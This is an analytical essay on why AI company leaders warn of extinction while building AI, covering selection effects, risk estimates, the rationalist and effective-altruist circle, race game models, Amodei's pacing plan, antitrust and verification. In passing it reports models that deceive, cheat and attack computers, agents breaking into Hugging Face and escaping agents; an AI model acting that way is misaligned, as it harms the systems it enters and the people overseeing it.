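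For the first argument he cites a survey of AI researchers, the examples of Hinton and Bengio, and people who left AI companies at some personal sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. If such people are as worried as the executives, people can reach the belief without a stake in an AI company, and an executive's stake is poor evidence that he made it up. But a given executive could still be repeating for profit what others sincerely think.

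Alexander also makes the people he cites sound more independent than they are. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton was at Google until 2023. He also says Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity. But Zvi says in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, so he evidently still had some, though he may have lost the rest by leaving.

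The second argument is that the leaders' concern predates their companies. Alexander reports that in 2013 Amodei was already debating how to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so the company cannot have caused that belief. The argument is weaker for Musk, who already had money in two AI start-ups when he first warned about AI in 2014, and for Altman, whose first blog post on the subject came only ten months before OpenAI and could be read as groundwork for it. If the dates are right, the belief came before the business, but that doesn't explain why a leader repeats it eleven years later, when he has a company to run.

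The third argument treats a warning as a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because it would not be worthwhile for someone insincere. If talk of extinction loses a company more money than it brings in, an executive who cared only about money would keep quiet. The facts behind this argument are the hardest to establish. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's statement might complicate Anthropic's share listing, but the listing went ahead two months later and was the largest ever. Executives also misjudge publicity quite often, so one could issue warnings in the hope of profit even if they lose the company money.

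Alexander's arguments are strong against the claim that the leaders invented the danger, but weaker against the claim that a leader believes in the danger and talks about it more because he has noticed that doing so helps his company.

### Why the same people invest and worry

In June 2015 Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). People often take the remark as a joke. Alexander, who thinks Altman lied constantly to Amodei when they worked together, calls it the one time Altman was completely honest.

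The two halves of the remark follow from one belief, that AI will become extremely powerful. Someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to put a fortune into it or to worry about it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". If a system can do the work of the best biologists, programmers and managers, cheaply and in millions of copies, customers will pay enormous sums for it, and it may cure diseases. But a system that can design a drug may also be able to design a pathogen, and if it can run a company without people, then people have fewer ways to stop it.

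Fear of AI is a reason not to build it, so a leader who fears it needs another reason to go ahead. The leaders usually say that others will build it anyway and less carefully. Self-interest is another possible reason. A founder can sincerely put the risk of disaster at 10% and still find the bet attractive, because he keeps a large share of the profit if he succeeds, while everyone on earth shares the risk.

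### Who chose to work on general AI

The belief in AI's power also helps explain why the heads of rival companies share the fear. When Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, most researchers considered general AI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, a subject for cranks. That had changed little by the time OpenAI was founded in 2015. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought OpenAI's founders were insane for announcing they would work on general AI. An ambitious researcher had good reasons to pick something narrower, such as speech recognition. Those who chose general AI anyway were mostly people who already thought it would change everything.

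This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters a group rather than by what happens to them afterward. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AI to transform the world in their lifetimes. Half of those 100 go into general AI, and so do 1% of the other 900. Even if nobody lies, learns anything new or coordinates their story with anyone else, 50 of the new field's 59 people, or 85%, will hold a belief that only 10% of all researchers hold.

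Beliefs about the danger probably also influence who founds an AI company and who warns about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone is unlikely to start a company to build it, and someone who thinks it is harmless has no reason to warn about it. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, runs a non-profit. Founders who warn are therefore likely to think the danger is real but small enough to accept.

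The effect should be weaker at companies that came to AI from an older business, which is consistent with Meta's leaders not signing the 2023 extinction statement. It should also apply to employees, whom Leicht describes in *The Flood* as an idiosyncratic crowd "deeply convinced of the singular importance of AI". All this makes it more plausible that the leaders are sincere, but it makes their agreement less useful as evidence about AI itself, since people who join a field because they hold a belief can be expected to agree on it.

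### Different odds, the same alarm

The leaders can share a concern without agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is. People often compare risks by expected deaths, which is the number of deaths in the worst case multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, a 10% chance 800 million, and a 25% chance 2 billion. Even the smallest of these figures is about twice the death toll of the Second World War, so a person who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 25% could both sign a sentence calling extinction from AI a global priority. They might still disagree about a pause, because delaying AI also delays any medicines it would bring, and that delay matters more to the person who thinks the risk is 2%.

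This kind of arithmetic can keep people worried almost no matter what they learn. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that misalignment would solve itself. Other people told him that he surely wasn't more than 99% certain, so he should keep working for the sake of the last 1%. In one sense they were right, since 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million. But according to the essay, his top priority had arguably just become 100 times less important, and nobody seemed to want to discuss that.

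The table gives what the four leaders have said about the odds, in their own words where possible.

| Leader | Date | Estimate | Outcome in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2015 | "probably most likely" | The end of the world |
| Amodei | October 2023 | "somewhere between 10 and 25%" | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Musk | March 2024 | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ending humanity |
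| Musk | February 2025 | "only a 20% chance" | "Annihilation" |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" | Catastrophe from AI, with no number |
| Amodei | September 2025 | "a 25% chance" | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Altman | July 2026 | Very low, with no number or range | AI wiping out humanity |
| Amodei | September 2026 | "some chance", but "not all that high" | Things going wrong |

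Most of these remarks come from podcasts and conference stages, where people speak loosely. Musk's two figures are about human extinction. Amodei's 2023 range also covered misuse by people and governments, and a civilisation-scale disaster could leave most people alive. His 25% and Musk's 20% are estimates of different things, though the figures are close. Only Altman's position seems to have changed much, from "most likely" to the "very low" reported in TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). If the first remark was a joke, even that change may mean little.

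Retellings can also change the timescale. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as saying he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", so by about 2036. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Within days, the summary above the Los Angeles Times article gave a more than 10% chance "this decade". When a journalist asked Altman about a 10% risk, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. According to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026), he added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", the companies had to act to avoid the risk entirely.

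Altman's doubt is reasonable. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences. A figure such as 10% expresses how strongly someone believes something, roughly as betting odds do. Listeners can infer that he does not consider the danger negligible and is less worried than someone who says 80%, but not that 10% is more accurate than 6%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes such numbers for making claims about catastrophe look precise and empirical, and calls for close study of how a catastrophe might happen.

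Amodei now has a similar objection. He told CNN in September 2026 that he used to give a single probability because it was easy, but that it makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what people do. As a made-up example, if good and bad policies are equally likely and lead to catastrophe 2% and 18% of the time, the overall chance is 10%, which is not the risk under either policy. The objection is sound, but he had said 25% a year earlier and was now saying "not all that high", two months before his company sold shares to the public. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of a narrower outcome, since the interviewer had asked whether AI could kill humans. He was also calling for a slowdown at the time, which someone trying to play down the danger would be unlikely to do.

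Events will not do much to settle who was right. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against a low estimate of the risk. Zvi, in *AI #194*, compares the problem to the American election of 2016, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have lost only a little credibility. Zvi thinks people who warn that AI may transform the world in 2027 should lose about as much if it does not. Suppose one person says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 and another says there is none. If people are still alive in 2036, that result favours the second person by only 10 to 9. If the first person had said 80%, it would favour the second by 5 to 1.

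### The circle behind the companies

Several of the founders learned from the same writers, went to the same meetings and took money from the same investors, so they did not all arrive at their fears independently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. He first aimed to build superintelligence, but he came to think that it would by default kill everyone, and began working on how to prevent that. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum where Legg later gave his estimates. Its regulars, who try to reason by the rules of probability, call themselves rationalists. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute and met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Although Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build general AI, Altman credited him in 2023 with interesting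 many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Bostrom, who knew Yudkowsky and drew on his work, presented the ideas in an academic form that busy people would read. Musk and Altman both recommended his book *Superintelligence*, and within months of its publication Musk, Hassabis and Legg signed the letter that came out of the Puerto Rico meeting.

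Effective altruism supplied money and staff. Members of the movement, which grew up around 2010, ask how they can do the most good with their money and careers, and they are especially open to arguments based on expected deaths. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Tallinn, the early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In a March 2023 reply to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, an effective altruist urged the movement to set aside its "all-too-close ties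 to the AI industry".

The circle also developed arguments for building AI. *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how safety work there turned into work on stronger models. Amodei argued for larger language models partly because safety researchers needed a system that could discuss human values meaningfully. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. He and other safety researchers also worked on training models with people's ratings of their answers, a method that later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Some argued that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and so prevent a more dangerous jump later.

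*What just happened?* says such arguments helped people deceive themselves and others about their motives, but it also describes safety researchers as more earnest about their effect on the world than any community of similar size. If that is right, a leader's fear of AI may be entirely sincere while his reasons for building it are partly excuses. Alexander's arguments concern only the fear, not the reasons for building.

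### Whether the circle taught itself an error

Some critics think the leaders believe their own warnings because a small, wealthy group has spent two decades persuading itself. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a detailed version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of extinction come from the same ideology, and that both lead people to build general AI. They prefer systems with a defined purpose because engineers can test their safety.

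Other critics question who counts as an expert. Karpf compares rationalism's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a government that ignores aviation engineers and instead pays drone bloggers to study the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. If nearly everyone who takes the job already believes in the danger, their agreement is very weak evidence that it is real. The linguist Emily Bender complains in an October 2026 essay in Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", saying that journalists defer to industry insiders and treat everyone else as a token sceptic. The essay itself accuses the technology companies of promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that "they now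 seem to believe this myth themselves".

These critics attack the belief, but most of what they say could be true even if the leaders hold it sincerely. Defenders reply that where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Zvi, in *AI #189*, calls the attacks on effective altruism ad hominem, meaning that they target the people rather than the argument. In 1939 Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, three Hungarian physicists who knew one another well, helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. They were right that a bomb was possible, even though a sceptic could have called them a small circle of frightened friends. Germany, however, never came close to building one.

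The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that describing the circle refutes its views. But it does not save the argument that the leaders must be right because they all agree and know the technology best, since people who learned a belief from one another are not independent witnesses. The idea is older than the circle, as Turing and Wiener had both raised it by 1960. The Prospect essay also objects that "general intelligence" is an arbitrary bundle of skills that happen to be commercially useful, and this objection does not depend on the leaders' social ties. A defender can answer that a system can do harm without an agreed definition of general intelligence, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

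## The view that competition forces them to build and to warn

Sincere fear explains why a leader would warn about AI, but not why he keeps building it. The leaders usually cite competition as the reason. They argue that no company can end the race by quitting alone, because its rivals would carry on, and that it is better for a careful company to lead than a reckless one. So each company keeps building and publicly asks for limits on everyone.

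People who hold this view often sound trapped. Sloan (2026) reports in *Pacing consensus* that by early September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some people in Silicon Valley "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel they can't stop on their own.

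Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, agree with the companies on this point. They report that Musk is in the race because he believes it would happen without him, and they describe leaders who fear a catastrophe as "stuck in a collective action problem". In such a problem, also called a coordination problem, everyone would prefer that all hold back, but nobody will hold back alone.

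The case for having a careful company among the leading AI developers rests on the claim that AI's danger depends on who builds it. Amodei argued in November that whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trained it and whether that developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If others will build AI anyway, a careful company that leaves the field will, as Lawfare puts it, "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

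Amodei also thinks that a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. By his own account, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice.

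*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes a more aggressive plan, drawn from the same premises, that Scott Alexander wants to keep available. The careful companies would accelerate as fast as they can, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Amodei denies that his race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best for the leading company, so both plans give Anthropic a reason to stay ahead.

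### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* is the main statement of this view by a company head. Amodei argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast is reckless. He writes that Anthropic looked for "a middle way" by trying to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially. By September he had decided that this was no longer enough without a slowdown.

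Amodei wants companies to use the extra time for alignment research. He compares alignment research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that a coordinated slowdown would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone could not expect to keep that advantage.

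He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who work inside large banks.
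2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists three things they could limit, namely the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software by itself, for example, would have to pass certain alignment tests before work on it continued.
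3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers this promise credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and managerial freedom. It points out that the other two steps also bind Anthropic's competitors. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* similarly notes that the limits on speed depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic alone. Someone who believes the argument from competition would expect this, but so would someone who thinks Amodei wants to hold back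 his rivals.

In November Amodei said that Anthropic, on its own, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Competition can explain why a company acting alone offers such a short delay, but if it can offer no more, unilateral promises will not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

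### A race between two firms

An invented example shows when public statements can help the companies slow down and when they can't. Two leading firms must each choose whether to race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does, and 5% if both slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival races also loses its influence over how AI develops. It considers that loss as bad as another 10 percentage points of risk, so slowing down alone is as bad for it as a 22% chance of catastrophe, compared with 20% if it races too.

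In the first case, the firms care only about safety and value influence only as a way to promote it. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, because it loses 20 by racing and 22 by slowing down. If it expects its rival to slow down, it will also slow down, since its loss is then 5 instead of 12. Both firms would therefore slow down if each were assured that the other would.

The assurance doesn't have to be strong. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, a firm's expected loss is 22 − 17*p* if it slows down and 20 − 8*p* if it races. Slowing down is the better choice once *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%. If a public statement raised each firm's estimate of *p* from 10% to 30%, both would switch from racing to slowing down. For firms like these, warning in public and endorsing a rival's warning are sensible ways to get out of the race.

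The example can also include a private gain from racing, such as profit or prestige, that a firm values as much as a 10-point reduction in risk. The table shows each firm's loss with and without this gain.

| The firm | Its rival | Cost if it cares only about safety | Cost with the private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 20 | 10 |
| Slows down | Slows down | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Slows down | 12 | 2 |
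| Slows down | Races | 22 | 22 |

Racing now lowers a firm's cost whatever its rival does, from 22 to 10 if the rival races and from 5 to 2 if the rival slows down. So both firms race and end up with a cost of 10 each, though both would prefer to slow down together at a cost of 5 each. The public, which gets none of the private gain, faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. Promises no longer help, because each firm would do best by persuading the other to slow down and then racing.

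An enforced penalty of more than 12 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. A penalty between 3 and 12 points would bring back the earlier situation, in which a firm slows down if it trusts its rival to do so. A leader in this position can keep racing and sincerely ask for a law against it, because a law that binds both firms would reduce his loss from 10 points to 5.

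The result depends on the size of the private gain. Below 7 points, the firms would still slow down if they trusted each other. Above 15 points, each firm would prefer both racing to both slowing down, so a leader who considered only his firm's interest would have no reason to want a joint slowdown.

Nobody can convert real profits into points of risk, but the profits at stake are enormous. Quartz reported that Amodei in January called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The version with a large private gain therefore seems closer to the truth, and Amodei's preference for regulation is consistent with that version. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's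 *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective way to slow down because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### Antitrust law

American law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output and treat it like price fixing, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it. The companies would face less legal risk if they did joint safety research while each set its own timetable, but in the example above they need to agree on the timetable.

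Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have no leaked documents and rely on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this amounts to an agreement, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable and don't object to the companies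 asking the government for regulation.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. That policy is a good model for sharing warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it leaves open whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the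 timing of releases. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but a much smaller one to most other safety work. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

### Checking compliance

Companies that agreed to slow down would still need to know whether their rivals were doing so. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to enforce a limit on it. Governments could limit inputs such as computing power, but Amodei concedes that companies might get around such limits.

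The arms-control treaties of the Cold War were easier to verify than a limit on AI development would be. The New Indian Express points out that the test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as his model for a speed limit, capped missiles, and satellites can count those. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

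Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, which would be enforced partly by monitoring chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments could find existing ones and track new ones. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict some research, because Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms can make models more capable without more chips. Amodei's speed limit would be harder to check than a halt, because inspectors would have to tell permitted progress from progress that was too fast.

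In November, according to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, asked others to do the same, and proposed using this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. But pretraining is only the first stage of training, and a company could make large gains in later stages that this figure would miss.

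Embedded evaluators could see much of what outsiders cannot. Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). Critics doubt the evaluators' power and independence. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Evaluators without legal backing could help firms that want to slow down trust one another, but they could not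 make a firm slow down if it had more to gain by racing.

### China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei wants a year or two, so if he also wants America to stay ahead, he needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

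He pursues both, and they may interfere with each other. He supports export controls and measures against model theft to lengthen the lead, but these give China reason to see a proposed slowdown as a trick. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep it out of global governance. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

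The New Indian Express compares the essay with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure the players are that there is a prize to win. In some cases both pause, and in others both race. In still others, both would like to pause but each fears being the only one to do so, as in the safety-only version of the example above.

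In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper thinks this is the case Amodei fears. In the model, however, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about incidents. A simple model can't settle policy, but this one gives a good reason to try harder to persuade China of the danger. Since the essay was published, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

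### A new company in answer to each old one

The most damaging objection is that people have used this reasoning to justify founding one competitor after another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, and Musk later wrote that he had wanted a counterweight to Google. Amodei joined OpenAI and came to think it was not careful enough either.

In 2017 Dario Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hedley suggested avoiding an arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how to raise more money and how to win. Amodei and his allies lost several such arguments, left, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later Musk,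 who had just signed the letter asking for a pause, launched xAI. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded another company, Safe Superintelligence.

Each founder may have been right that the existing companies were careless, but each also gave those companies a new rival. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within five months the company had merged its two main AI research groups to move faster. New companies also make an agreement harder to keep. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two companies but only 59% with five.

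Musk replies that the race would go on without him. The companies' older argument, that early progress would prevent a more dangerous jump later, has become less convincing now that Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. He concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field, and says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. But he argues that its example has made other companies safer, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

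Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but thinks that even the "top" in its "race to the top" is woefully inadequate. If so, the company has sped up the AI race in exchange for safety practices that won't be good enough when they are needed. Zvi also points out that Amodei concedes the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could then set a good example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else.

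Buterin objects to the founders' confidence in themselves. He compares Alexander's plan with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the race, and finds essentially the same argument in both: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Every company in the race can reason this way, including those Anthropic was founded to improve on.

Nobody can know how the past ten years would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google already had DeepMind, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so somebody would probably have built such models eventually. But the claim that others would build general AI anyway was much weaker in 2015, when few people were seriously trying. It is stronger today in large part because of the companies founded on it.

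## The view that warnings bring publicity, investors and trust

Some critics think AI chief executives warn of extinction because the warnings benefit their companies. Competition may explain why a company keeps building AI while asking everyone to slow down, but its chief executive could do both without mentioning extinction. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online course company Coursera, told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that many businesses have strong incentives to "hype up AI fears", because the fear gets people talking, impresses investors and helps persuade governments to act against free competing models.

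Ng was describing motives. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that the warnings are part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risks can still be real. A dentist who warns people about sugar may gain patients, but sugar still causes tooth decay. To establish a motive, critics would have to show that leaders warn because of the benefit, for instance that they warn more when it helps them and stop when it doesn't.

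### Danger as a sign of power

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who studies technology and society, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who attacks a technology but accepts its promoters' claims about its power helps them advertise it. Vinsel was originally criticizing academics and journalists, not company heads. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, describes a related complaint he made in 2024, that researchers who deplore the harms of technology prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, rather than the technologies that are hurting people now.

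Richard Seymour applied the word "criti-hype" to the industry itself in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The reasoning is that a machine that could destroy humanity must also be worth an enormous share of society's money. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Engineers call a regular pattern in its behaviour a goal for convenience, and he thinks the alarm comes from treating that label as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings spread widely in September, believe what they say. His version of criti-hype therefore doesn't require anyone to be lying, which makes it harder to refute than Ng's but also means that it tells us little about anyone's motives.

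The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents bring AI companies press coverage and impress potential investors. Marx considers the environmental damage these companies do a greater threat.

Serazio jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it "can surely handle some work emails". But his own research on advertising somewhat weakens the idea that danger sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The ones he describes show AI organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and helping with eulogies. The companies seem to sell convenience when they advertise to ordinary households. If danger helps to sell AI at all, it probably does so to investors, governments and large firms, which buy based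 on what they expect the technology to do next.

### What experiments on warning labels found

Psychologists have tested whether a warning can attract customers, though not with AI. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 American college students labelled descriptions of twelve invented television films. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) reports that warnings drew more viewers to violent films than purely informational labels did, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on health. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect. The usual explanation is that people resent being told what to do and so want the thing more.

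The effect may depend on an unusually prominent label. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, pointed out that in most such experiments people knew little about the product except that somebody had warned against it. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs and games, with the age and content symbols at their normal size. On a ten-point scale, the pupils rated the attractiveness of products without an age symbol 6.00 on average, and products meant for older children 6.01. Products with content warnings averaged 5.94, compared with 6.08 for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

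People may also treat a danger to themselves differently. In his 1998 experiment, Bushman offered another 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. Some saw a warning that the Surgeon General had linked fatty food to heart disease. They wanted to taste the full-fat cheese about as much as students who saw no label, but tended to pick one with less fat when they had to choose a cheese to eat. Bushman reasoned that people can tell themselves that violent television harms only others, but can't believe that fat clogs only other people's arteries.

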